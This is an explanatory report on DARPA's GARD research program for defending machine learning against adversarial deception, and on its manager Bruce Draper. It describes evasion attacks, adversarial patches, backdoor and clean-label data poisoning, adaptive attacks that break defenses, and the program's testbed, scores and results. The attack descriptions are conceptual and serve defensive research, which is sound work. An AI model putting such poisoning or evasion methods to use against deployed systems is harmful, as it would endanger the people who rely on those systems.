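# Bruce Draper and DARPA's GARD program for defending machine learning against deception

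## How GARD was designed and how Draper came to run it, 2019 to 2020

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the US Defense Department's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Over about four years, DARPA paid universities and companies to find ways of protecting machine learning systems from people who try to fool them. Machine learning software learns a task from examples, such as recognizing road signs from thousands of labelled photographs, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist on loan from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, designed the program and opened it to proposals in February 2019, but left before the research began that December. Bruce Draper, a professor of computer vision at Colorado State University, ran it from then until 2023.

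### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine learning system's input to make the system give a wrong output. Draper gave the two best-known examples in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, a podcast interview from his last months at DARPA. In one, researchers add a little noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labels the result a gibbon. In the other, someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver would still read it correctly. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the statement that announced GARD, put the mistaken limit at 45 mph and noted that a car acting on it would accelerate through the stop.

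The noise on the panda is faint but calculated. An attacker works out which way to shift each pixel so that the small shifts together change the label the system assigns. Ordinary camera noise would almost never produce such a pattern by chance, so a system can cope well with blur and grain and still fail against an attacker.

Both examples are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained system but not the system itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished system fails later. For example, an attacker might create a backdoor by adding training pictures that carry a small mark and a false label. The finished system then performs normally until the mark appears in an input, so a tester who tries only ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong.

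Attacks can also be digital or physical. The panda attack is digital because the attacker edits the image file before it reaches the classifier. In the stop sign attack, which is physical, the attacker alters the sign itself and the camera captures the change. Most research before GARD dealt with digital attacks on still images. DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, gave physical attacks special weight because they get past any defense that guards only the data inside the system.

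Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including the numerical weights it learned in training, and can calculate the most damaging change directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and watch the outputs, and has to work by trial and error. DARPA added blind attacks, also known as transfer attacks, in which the attacker knows little about the target and cannot query it. The attacker usually builds a substitute model and looks for an input that fools it. If the same input also fools the target, keeping the target secret provides little protection.

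The problem extends beyond images. Tom Goldstein, whose group at the University of Maryland became one of the GARD teams, listed altered audio clips that evade copyright detectors, clothing that hides its wearer from person-tracking software, and buy and sell orders that confuse trading bots.

### Siegelmann's design

DARPA does no research in house. It hires program managers, who design or inherit a research program, fund outside teams, called performers, to do the work, and judge their progress. Managers come mostly on leave from universities and companies and, as Draper explained to the Open Source Initiative, may not stay longer than five years. A four-year program can therefore easily outlast the person who thought of it. Siegelmann arrived in July 2016, according to UMass Amherst, and worked first in DARPA's hardware office, then in its Information Innovation Office, where GARD began.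 Siegelmann's largest program there, Lifelong Learning Machines, concerned systems that keep learning once in use.

Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* reported the plan for GARD in January 2019. DARPA briefed prospective applicants on February 6 and published the full solicitation on February 12, with Siegelmann as technical contact.

DARPA designed GARD in response to repeated failures to defend machine learning against attack. Researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, but new attacks soon got around the defenses built for known ones, and defenses failed outside the conditions they were built for. DARPA described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" and cited theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition, might be unavoidable.

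One existing method, adversarial training, came closer to a general defense. The developer's software looks for the most damaging small change to each training example, within a cap on the size of the change, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The method aims to resist every attack that stays under the cap, however the attacker found it. DARPA called this promising but noted that training was slow and that the protection held only for the chosen measure of size. For example, if the cap limits how much any single pixel may change, the training offers no assurance against a sticker, which changes a small patch of pixels completely and so exceeds the cap.

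In response, Siegelmann's program had three objectives: a theory of what makes a machine learning system vulnerable or defensible, defense algorithms that work against broad classes of attack, and a way to evaluate defenses by scenario. A scenario specifies the attacker's knowledge and resources, the system's task, and how much time and computing power the defender has. A defense that takes a minute per image may suit an analyst sorting photographs but be too slow for a car. DARPA therefore wanted to learn which defense was best in a given situation, and it set numerical targets for each phase.

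Siegelmann's model for a broad defense was the immune system, which, in the words of DARPA's announcement, "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack" so as to respond better next time. Fixed defenses, by contrast, could not adapt to new attacks. The solicitation invited methods inspired by immunity, the contest between bacteria and viruses, and sensory perception, but DARPA warned applicants that likeness to biology was not evidence of robustness and that it would score every method on how well it defended.

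DARPA divided the work according to these objectives. One group of performers would develop theory and defenses, and another would build the testbed, the software for running attacks against those defenses. No organization in the defense group could also hold the testbed contract. DARPA cited conflicts of interest and wanted objective test and evaluation, which means checking a system before anyone buys or uses it, usually by people who did not build it. The inventor of a defense has little reason to look for the attack that breaks it. A separate government evaluator would write the scenarios and run the tests.

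DARPA planned 48 months of work, in which both the sensing and the attacks would become harder:

| Phase | Length | What the defended system senses with | What the attacks add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | A single camera or audio source | Evasion or poisoning, as each team chose |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors of one kind, such as multiple cameras | Black-box attacks, backdoors, attacks in combination |
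| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor together, such as audio with video | White-box attacks and more resources for the attacker |

Every team building defenses had to work on still images and also on audio, video or both. The image tests were to use datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a public set of more than a million labelled photographs, because DARPA thought much of the earlier work relied too heavily on toy datasets. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

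The solicitation also limited performers to defending against attacks that had appeared in the open literature, including any published while the program ran, and barred them from using the money to invent new ones. It excluded attacks on military systems and any extension to military datasets, since DARPA classed GARD as basic research. It also excluded data theft, ordinary cybersecurity and methods that only detected attacks.

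GARD stands for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, but testing only against published attacks could not guarantee robustness. Such a test can show that a defense fails, but passing it is little evidence that the defense would withstand an attack nobody has published yet. Only the theoretical work could supply something like a guarantee. Because the program also banned military data, the Pentagon could not tell from good results on public photographs alone how a fielded system would perform. In return, the teams could work and publish openly.

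### Draper's route to the program

Draper had spent most of his career teaching computers to interpret images. He earned a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1993 with a thesis on using reinforcement learning, learning by trial and reward, to control how a program analyzes a picture. He then spent three years on a DARPA program for unmanned ground vehicles, an early form of self-driving car, he recalls in *Research Background*. In 1996 he moved to Colorado State University, where he and Ross Beveridge directed the Computer Vision Lab until 2019.

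The most cited paper on Draper's CV, from 2010, describes a program that tracks an object through a video by learning a filter that responds to the object's appearance and updating the filter as the object moves. Much of the other work listed there is on face recognition, and a good part of that is about evaluation. Draper, Beveridge and their colleagues released software for comparing face recognition algorithms, worked on statistical methods for comparing them, and helped write public challenge problems for the field. None of his twenty most cited papers is about adversarial attacks, but GARD's third objective was a fair, repeatable test of rival methods, and his experience with evaluation was clearly relevant to that.

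Draper had also done research funded by DARPA. Colorado State University (2011) announced a $625,000 DARPA grant to his team for software that would describe pictures in words, with remote surveillance as a possible use. When DARPA's director, Steven Walker, toured the campus in May 2018, Draper demonstrated Diana, an on-screen avatar that could interpret pointing, a head shake or a thumbs up (Colorado State University, *Director of U.S. military research visits infectious disease, energy, computer vision labs*, 2018).

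Draper joined DARPA as a program manager in 2019. He told the Open Source Initiative that he was looking for something that needed defending and settled on adversarial attacks, which had first appeared in his own research area, the intersection of computer vision and machine learning. He said another manager had just set up a program on the subject but "had to leave DARPA unexpectedly." Draper took over "shortly before the project started."

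The dates support his account but don't establish the month of the handover. Siegelmann spent three years at the agency, according to Federal News Network, which interviewed her in 2020. Three years from July 2016 would put her departure at about the middle of 2019. The interview gives no reason for it. Proposals had been due on April 11, so DARPA probably chose the teams in the months around the change of manager. The solicitation had told applicants to assume a December 1 start, and the first awards began soon after that date. HigherGov's *HR00112020003*, a commercial copy of federal award data, lists a start date of December 6, 2019, for the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and HigherGov's *HR00112020007* lists December 12 for the University of Maryland.

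Siegelmann designed GARD, and Draper ran it for most of its duration. DARPA credited her with creating the program when it awarded her a medal in 2020, UMass Amherst reported, and Draper lists it on his CV as inherited. By the schedule in the solicitation, his term covered all of the first two phases and most of the third.

Press reports have muddled this chronology. When DARPA (2021) released a set of GARD's tools to the public that December, MeriTalk reported the release as the launch of the program, which had already been running for two years. NDTV later wrote that GARD had been investigating adversarial attacks since 2022. A reader who relied on either report would think that Draper founded the program or that the work was much newer than it was. Colorado State University's *Bruce Draper*, a profile for journalists, also wrongly puts the DARPA job before his arrival at the university,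 where he had taught for more than twenty years before he joined DARPA.

GARD was one of five programs that Draper managed. He created two of the others. Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance combined augmented reality with AI to coach people through unfamiliar work, such as battlefield medicine or aircraft repair. The Geometries of Learning used the mathematics of high-dimensional surfaces to predict how neural networks behave in new conditions. He inherited the remaining two. Learning with Less Labeling aimed to reduce the number of labelled examples needed for training, and Communicating with Computers dealt with richer ways for people and machines to interact.

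On April 9, 2020, Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology said that they would lead one of the GARD teams. Some coverage took this to mean that Intel was running GARD, and Biometric Update amended its article, *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing*, the next day to note that DARPA remained in charge. The article also cited a report that 15 other organizations were taking part, including IBM, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins University.

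Intel and Georgia Tech's first task was to make object detection harder to fool by using the coherence of real scenes, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020). Objects in a real scene fit together in space, persist from one video frame to the next and make sense in their surroundings. To fool a detector that uses these relations, an attacker has to make a false object satisfy all of them at once.

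## The tools GARD built and what its tests showed, 2020 to 2023

### How DARPA scored a defense

DARPA judged GARD's defenses by how much of a system's accuracy they restored under attack. The solicitation defined two scores, both calculated from four measurements:

- N: accuracy with no attack and no defense
- P: accuracy under attack with no defense
- B: accuracy under attack with a baseline defense, a simple known method used for comparison
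- M: accuracy under attack with the new defense

The first score, (M − P) / (N − P), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores. It is 0 for a defense that does nothing and 1 for a defense that cancels the attack. The second score, (M − P) / (B − P), compares the new defense with the baseline, so a score of 2 means that it restores twice as much accuracy. DARPA raised the targets in each phase:

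| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score, all types of input | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Second score, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second score, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

The second score has a ceiling that depends on the baseline. A defense that brings accuracy back to N scores (N − P) / (B − P). If the baseline restores a tenth of the lost accuracy, such a defense scores 10. The last target for sound and video was therefore possible only where the baseline restored 1% or less of the lost accuracy, unless a defense could raise accuracy above its normal level.

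DARPA warned applicants that a simpler measure, N − M, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense." It also planned to consider computing time, energy use and how much the attacker needed to know. Because results vary with the inputs, it set the targets at the 90th percentile of scores from random samples. It is unclear from the wording whether nine in ten samples had to reach the target or only one in ten.

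### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

GARD's testbed, Armory, is software that takes these measurements the same way each time. A researcher writes a configuration file specifying the dataset, model, attack, defense and measures to record. According to Armory's *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed*, one command then starts a container, a sealed package of the necessary software, on the researcher's own computer or in the cloud. Inside the container, Armory loads the data and the trained model and applies the defense. It records how the model performs on unaltered inputs, runs the attack, and records how the model performs on the altered inputs. Then it saves the results and removes the container. Another team can repeat the test from the same file, or edit the file to try a different attack on the same defense.

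This swapping works because Armory's attacks and defenses all follow the format of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that IBM began before GARD. ART already contained attacks for testing models, methods for hardening them and detectors that flag altered inputs, and it worked with the main machine learning frameworks. DARPA (2021) described the early library as a way for academics to share work. GARD added datasets, evaluation methods and complete testing procedures, aiming to make ART a standard. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper likewise said that GARD took IBM's toolbox and improved it. ART also covers attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data, which GARD's research excluded.

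### The test scenarios

The early scenarios mostly involved digital attacks on a single source of data. In one, the system had to identify a speaker from a recording while the attacker tried to avoid recognition or impersonate someone else. In another, a model sorted overhead photographs into 45 types of scene. In Armory's early figures, that model was 93% accurate on clean images and 6% accurate after the attacker added the same noise pattern to every image.

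By July 2021, according to Armory's *Scenarios*, the tests included finding objects in xView, a public collection of satellite images, and classifying land from radar and optical images together. In the second test, the attacker could alter only one of the two kinds of image. A speech recognition scenario, updated in June 2022, let the attacker aim for a transcript that contradicted what the speaker had said.

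During 2022 the program made heavy use of CARLA, a driving simulator. In one CARLA scenario, the system followed a single pedestrian through a video, and the attacker had to fool it with a patch whose pattern stayed the same from frame to frame. In harder versions, available by October, the system tracked several pedestrians at once or detected street objects with a color camera and a depth sensor, and the attacker could interfere with both sensors. Armory's files for the seventh evaluation include object detection from overhead, where cars and people are small and the patch lies elsewhere in the scene.

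In other scenarios, the attacker poisons the training data. The simplest is a backdoor attack on a road sign classifier, in which the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images and gives them false labels. A clean-label attack makes faint changes to the pictures but leaves the labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find no mistake. Witches' Brew needs no trigger. The attacker chooses a few test images in advance and poisons the training data so that the finished system gets those images wrong. Armory includes two artificial defenses for comparison, one that discards training examples at random and one that discards exactly the poisoned examples.

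### What the baseline results showed

Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) gives real values for N, P and B. Because the task is object detection, the evaluation uses mean average precision (mAP) instead of accuracy. mAP is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system finds and labels objects. The baseline defense is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image and may discard some of the attack with it.

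With no attack, the detector had an mAP of 0.284 (N). An adversarial patch of 75 by 75 pixels reduced it to 0.071 (P), and compression raised it only to 0.094 (B). The baseline's first score is therefore (B − P) / (N − P) = 0.023 / 0.213, or 0.11.

A new defense that reached 0.141 would restore 0.070, for a first score of 0.070 / 0.213 = 0.33 and a second score of 0.070 / 0.023 = 3.04. The first score would barely pass the target for the first phase, but the second would pass the target for the last phase, even though the detector would still be working at half its normal level. The second score is so high because compression restored only 0.023. If compression had restored twice as much, the same defense would have a second score of 1.52.

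In Armory's tests of two attacks at three patch sizes, the baseline defense, compression, left the detector with a lower mAP than no defense in four of the six combinations. In those cases B − P is negative, so a defense that helps gets a negative second score. Compression also reduced mAP on unattacked images from 0.284 to 0.232. Neither score includes this kind of loss, because N always comes from the undefended system.

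Results on other tasks were similar. The table below draws on Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* for overhead detection, *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* for tracking, and *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* for speech. The last column shows the result of applying DARPA's first formula to the baseline defense.

| Task | Measure | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, baseline defense | First score of baseline |
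|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in satellite images | mAP | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Simulated street objects from overhead | mAP | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| One simulated pedestrian in video | Overlap with true position | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Several simulated pedestrians in video | Combined tracking score | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.00 |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.53 | −0.19 |

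The second target could be a poor fit for a real scenario, as the single-pedestrian test shows. On those figures, even a perfect defense would have scored about 8, below the second-phase target of 10 and far below the final target of 100.

The overhead row uses the weaker of two attacks. The stronger one cut mAP from 0.65 to 0.05 and caused the detector to report about 56 nonexistent objects per image. Armory has no baseline result (B) for the stronger attack with the color camera alone, because the compression code was incompatible with the way the attack calculates its changes, so the second score can't be calculated. Adding a depth sensor helped only a little. With both sensors under attack, mAP fell from 0.66 to 0.14, and the baseline defense raised it to 0.16.

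In the speech tests, attackers added noise to make the transcript reverse a sentence's meaning, for example by turning "he is a good person" into "he is a bad person." When the noise had a hundredth of the power of the speech, 98% of the transcripts contradicted the original sentence. The baseline defense, MP3 compression, reduced that share to 96%. Against much fainter noise, it reduced the share from 53% to 34%.

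These results are all for simple reference defenses supplied with the testbed. GARD's performers were trying to improve on these defenses, so the figures show how hard the tests were but not how well the program's best defenses worked.

### Photographs of printed patches

Most of Armory's patches are inserted digitally. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) studied printed patches designed to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as a person or a suitcase. The team worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that also supplied datasets and scenarios for Armory.

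The team made 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten target objects and three detection models. A pattern that works on screen often fails once someone prints it and photographs it from an angle. To prevent this, the researchers optimized each patch to work on average across many backgrounds, sizes and rotations. In the summer of 2019, before GARD's research began, 20 volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places with their phones, producing the 1,011 pictures that make up APRICOT.

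The printed patches were much less effective than the digital versions. Patches built for a detector called Faster R-CNN made it report the intended object 50% of the time when the researchers inserted them digitally, but only 17% of the time when they were printed and photographed. Patches used against a different model from the one they were built for usually did worse still, and some never made the model report the intended object in a photograph.

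Printing and lighting may not explain the whole drop, because the photographed patches also covered less of the image, typically about 2% compared with 5% to 25% for the digital ones, and larger patches worked better. Causing a false detection of any kind was easier, and 38% of photographed patches did so on Faster R-CNN. However, in the digital tests square patches often produced "kites" and round ones "doughnuts," so some of these errors probably came from the patch's outline rather than its adversarial pattern.

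Another limitation of APRICOT is that the patches in its photographs are fixed, so an attacker cannot adapt them to a new defense. A later dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, solved this with more than 1,000 pictures of green panels in real scenes. Software can replace a panel with any patch and adjust the patch's colors to the lighting, which the dataset also records. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger attack made the detector report the object the attacker intended 99% of the time, with and without JPEG compression.

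### Practice on broken defenses

A defense can look strong because its inventor tested it badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defenses and found that all of them failed against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defense.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) tested JPEG compression as a defense for an object detector on xView. Against an attack that didn't take compression into account, it raised mean average precision (mAP) from 0.071 to 0.178. Compression normally prevents an attacker from calculating which pixel changes will do the most damage, so the researchers adapted their attack to calculate the changes as if compression left the image unchanged. mAP under compression then fell to 0.095. DARPA's first score for the same defense would drop from 0.53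 to 0.12.

Google Research built a set of self-study exercises for GARD around this problem. The exercises contain defenses that DARPA called "test dummies." Each represents a common idea for protecting a model, and each is known to be broken. Researchers learn how to test new defenses properly by finding out why these fail. The need for such practice continued. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) observes that, apart from adversarial training, defenses of that general type backed only by experiments had all been broken.

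On December 21, 2021, DARPA presented Armory, ART, APRICOT and the self-study exercises as a public collection called Holistic Evaluation of Adversarial Defenses. The contributors were Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Much of the material was already available, and Liu and colleagues had used a model from Armory before the announcement. The collection gave outside researchers one place to find the software, the data and some training in how to use them.

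### What the performers published

Liu and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, developed Segment and Complete, one of the GARD-funded defenses with detailed public results. It is designed to find an adversarial patch and black it out before the image reaches the detector. A small neural network first marks the pixels that look like part of a patch. The attacker may be able to fool this network too, so a second step covers every square area that closely matches the marked pixels. If the first step is only slightly wrong, the second provably covers the whole patch.

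On xView, the defended detector's mAP was 0.230 under a 75-by-75 patch attack adapted to the defense, compared with 0.071 undefended and 0.272 with no attack. That gives a first score of 0.79, above the second-phase target but below the final one. Unlike compression, the defense did not reduce performance on clean images.

The second score for the same defense depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With JPEG compression as the baseline, it is 6.6, more than twice the final target for images. Adversarial training, which DARPA had suggested as a baseline, was even less effective against these patches and would make the score 10.6. A simple smoothing filter would make it about 20. A fourth method tested in the same paper left the detector worse off than no defense and would make the score about −27.

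The team ran these tests itself, using the strongest adaptive attack its members could find, and the results are not official GARD scores. The evidence from printed patches is more limited. Of the 138 APRICOT photographs used for testing, the defense cut the number with successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial object detection, found that PAD, a newer method that also looks for patches, had only limited effect, and that Segment and Complete performed about the same. In one example, PAD found only one of two patches.

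GARD also funded theoretical work, including work on certified defenses, which come with a proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the system's answer. In randomized smoothing, for example, the system classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, and the size of the majority determines how large a change it can withstand. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) applied the noise to the network's internal representation of an image instead of the image. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), which GARD funded under an agreement titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning," dealt with how a classifier performs on its worst cases instead of on average.

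Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, noted that defenses with either proofs of this kind or good experimental results typically require at least ten times as much computation to train or run a system. No efficient defense had come into wide use.

Intel and Georgia Tech released the code for their GARD submissions, along with trained models and tools for collecting data in CARLA, but Intel Labs gives no scores with them. DARPA's official program page, *GARD*, lists the public tools but no results. There appears to be no public final technical report or set of final scores for any team, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team met the targets for the last phase.

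Xu and colleagues, most of them at Intel, published a test that bears on how far GARD's simulated results apply to the physical world. In the seventh evaluation, software pasted the attacker's patch into a finished image from the CARLA simulator. The researchers rebuilt 20 similar scenes and had CARLA draw the patch as part of each scene, so that the weather and nearby objects affected its appearance. They measured average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

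Without a patch, the detector scored 44.81%. An attack based on Armory's example settings, which did not account for how the simulator would draw the patch, lowered the score only to 38.73%. The researchers then changed the attack so that it checked the simulator's output at every step and used a simpler drawing program to work out which way to adjust the pixels. The score fell to 0%. An attack that works on pasted patches may therefore do little harm in a rendered scene unless the attacker takes the rendering into account.

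Xu and colleagues also made patches that a person would be unlikely to notice. GARD's setup let the attacker change the pixels in a patch without limit, which tends to produce conspicuous patterns. Xu's team instead started from an ordinary piece of street art and changed each color value by no more than about 3% of its range. The detector's score still fell from 43.29% to 4.22%. Faint changes are a particular problem for defenses that rely on finding the patch. Liu and colleagues had already found that Segment and Complete was less effective when patches were harder to see, though it still did better than no defense.

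## Draper's public case for defending AI early and openly, 2021 to 2023

Draper made his public case for GARD in four places over about fourteen months. DARPA quoted him when it released the open tools on December 21, 2021, and Air & Space Forces Magazine published an interview with him on January 7, 2022. His Federal News Network interview is undated but probably took place that same winter, because he said in it that GARD had started about two years earlier and had about two years left. He gave the fullest version of his case on the Open Source Initiative podcast of February 9, 2023.

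### Camouflage for machines

Draper told Federal News Network that an adversarial attack is "sort of like camouflage for machines." He also compared it to "one grain of sand in just the right spot" in a machine. An attack can hide a real object from a vision system or make the system report one that isn't there, and a person looking at the same scene may notice nothing. Either error would worry an intelligence agency searching satellite images.

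He also explained how the threat differs from hacking. Only machine learning programs are vulnerable to it, but an attacker can reach a program that isn't connected to a network, because the attack arrives through the program's inputs. This is clearest for physical attacks. Digital attacks usually require access to the data. Draper acknowledged that an attacker targeting software that analyzes financial records would first have to get into the database.

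Draper conceded that there were few known attacks. MITRE kept a public list, and he described most of the cases on it as mischief. He added that the victim of a good attack doesn't know it is happening, so the list may be too short. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulated contest between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organizations knew of adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic" and had no tools for dealing with it. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who has broken many published defenses, had a similar doubt about the research itself, and asked on one slide of *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), "Who even is the adversary here?"

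### Acting before large attacks

Draper wanted defenses in use before attacks became common. He told the Open Source Initiative that people had connected the world's computers before thinking much about malicious users, and that cyber defenders had been catching up ever since. AI was not yet as widespread, he said, so there was still time to avoid the same mistake. He didn't expect companies to build defenses unprompted. He thought Silicon Valley had done so little work on defense partly because most commercial AI, such as movie recommendation, was not safety-critical and its mistakes hurt nobody.

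To show how fast the threat was moving, Draper said the first research papers appeared around 2015 and an attack with commercial consequences followed as early as 2017. But the research began before 2015. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to 2004 work on fooling spam filters and cites attacks on image recognition from 2013. Draper's date better fits the panda example, from a paper that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues posted in December 2014.

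Draper said that in the 2017 case, malware makers fooled a security company's AI malware detector and then attacked the company's customers. The date and the description of the attackers come from him. If he was right, the move from research to crime took about four years for modern neural networks and thirteen for machine learning as a whole, slower than he suggested.

Draper's main example of the danger was a city full of self-driving cars. An adversary who made them crash could disrupt the city without attacking any military target, so Draper regarded protecting private cars as part of national defense. He applied the same reasoning to other countries' software, because companies everywhere buy and combine each other's products.

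The example is a good argument for protecting civilian systems, but adversarial attacks may not be the most likely way to cause such a disaster. An altered stop sign affects only the cars that pass it. To stop a whole city, an attacker would need to alter many signs, poison a model that many cars share, or break into the cars over a network. Breaking in over a network is ordinary hacking, which GARD did not cover, and so is disabling a car's brakes, another of Draper's examples.

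### The comparison with cryptography

In DARPA's 2021 statement, Draper said GARD was "taking a page from cryptography," where people had learned that technology improves "if you are open to letting people take a run at things." Cryptographers publish a new cipher, invite others to break it, and trust it only after many have tried and failed.

Open testing has been much better at exposing weak defenses in machine learning than at producing strong ones. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses in a single paper. In his 2022 talk, Carlini said that cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, the standard cipher for protecting data, which he called "basically perfect." After more than six years of work on adversarial attacks, he said, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

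In an earlier talk, Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, asked whether the field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He answered "Maybe not" and gave three reasons. One was how often an attack has to succeed before experts call a system broken. Using figures from the computer scientist David Evans, he compared three fields:

| Field | Attack success rate that experts accept | Rate at which they call it broken |
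|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1, or one in two | 2^0, or every time |

Another reason was that the field's usual measure of how much an attacker has changed an image poorly reflects what a person sees. Carlini concluded that machine learning was "crypto pre-Shannon," a reference to Claude Shannon, who gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s. His last reason was that models also fail when their inputs change in ordinary ways, without an attacker.

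Cryptographers have no proof that AES is secure, but they trust it because years of attacks have failed. They can also compare any attack with the work of guessing the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and if someone finds a method that needs far fewer guesses, experts can agree that the cipher is weaker than it should be. Machine learning has no comparable standard, so a defense that survives public testing may only have faced weak attacks.

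Cryptographers can also publish everything about a cipher except the key, and a user whose key leaks can choose another. A white-box attacker already has the whole model, and most defenses have no equivalent of a key that the defender could change. Draper's comparison is therefore a good argument for testing defenses in public, but it gives little reason to expect that testing alone will produce a defense as strong as AES.

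### Publishing the attacks

GARD's tools include working attacks, which could save a real attacker some effort. Developers need them too, because they cannot test a defense without attacking it. GARD banned inventing new attacks, so the tools mostly collected methods that were already public. The tools probably help defenders more, since a developer should test against every method, while an attacker needs only one that works.

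The alternative is to keep systems and their defenses secret. Rando and colleagues accept that AI companies have protected users partly through secrecy, but argue that it also prevents outsiders from testing the defenses rigorously. They cite earlier cases in computer security where restrictions on researchers left serious flaws in place.

Openness has limits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) studied certified defenses in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. An attacker who sees the certified limit for an input knows which changes are too small to be worth trying. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing that limit only to trusted users. A developer could do this and still publish the method.

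A different worry is that researchers already put too much effort into attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defenses among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security. At security conferences and journals, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by about two to one. Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives. An attack paper needs to show only one success, often under favorable conditions, while reviewers expect a defense to withstand many attacks without making the system slower or less accurate.

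The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers, while one on certified defenses cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers and accepts that researchers have to understand a new threat before they can defend against it. But Zhang finds this a weak excuse in areas that researchers have studied for years, such as adversarial examples.

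### Spreading new defenses through a shared library

Draper did not expect any defense to last. He told the Open Source Initiative that cyber defense had never found a "silver bullet" and that he didn't anticipate one for AI. He hoped developers would all build on ART, GARD's shared library of attacks and defenses. Then, when a new attack appeared, people around the world would work on a defense, and developers could download it at once because their systems already used the same format.

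Software companies distribute security updates in a similar way, but many AI defenses are harder to install. Adversarial training requires the developer to retrain the model. Some certified defenses also require special training and work only with certain kinds of network. Randomized smoothing is easier to add because, as Cullen and colleagues note, it changes only what happens before the input enters the model and after the output leaves it. However, the system must process many noisy copies of each input, which could be too slow for a car. A shared library makes a defense easier to find and try, but the developer may still have to retrain the model or use more computation.

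### Measurements for regulators and insurers

Asked about AI regulation, Draper said he was not well qualified to judge particular policies. He wanted rules that protected people without crippling the industry, but didn't know where the "sweet spot" was. He said nobody could write sensible rules without knowing how vulnerable a system was, and he hoped that Armory, GARD's testbed, would help measure this. He thought insurers would be interested too, since they might have to pay for crashes. Military buyers had the same problem with commercial AI. "How do you vet that—how do you know if it's safe?" he asked in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

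Draper acknowledged to the Open Source Initiative that a system loses "a little bit of accuracy" when it is made more robust. He wanted tests to show how much accuracy a buyer would lose and how much robustness they would gain. He said there was "always" such a tradeoff, but GARD's own results don't fully support that. JPEG compression made an object detector noticeably worse on clean satellite images, while Segment and Complete did not.

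To estimate losses from attacks, an insurer has to know how often people will attempt them, how often those attempts will succeed and how much each success will cost. Armory estimates only the success rate, and only for the attacks in the test.

### The missing theory

Draper acknowledged in 2023 that although defenses and tests were improving, "the practice is ahead of the theory." He said researchers had no measure of security comparable to key length in cryptography. About a year earlier, he had told Federal News Network that GARD's goals included a theory because "we're always worried about the unknown attack."

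Certified defenses come closest to what he wanted. For randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, the size of the change that cannot alter the winning label is

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

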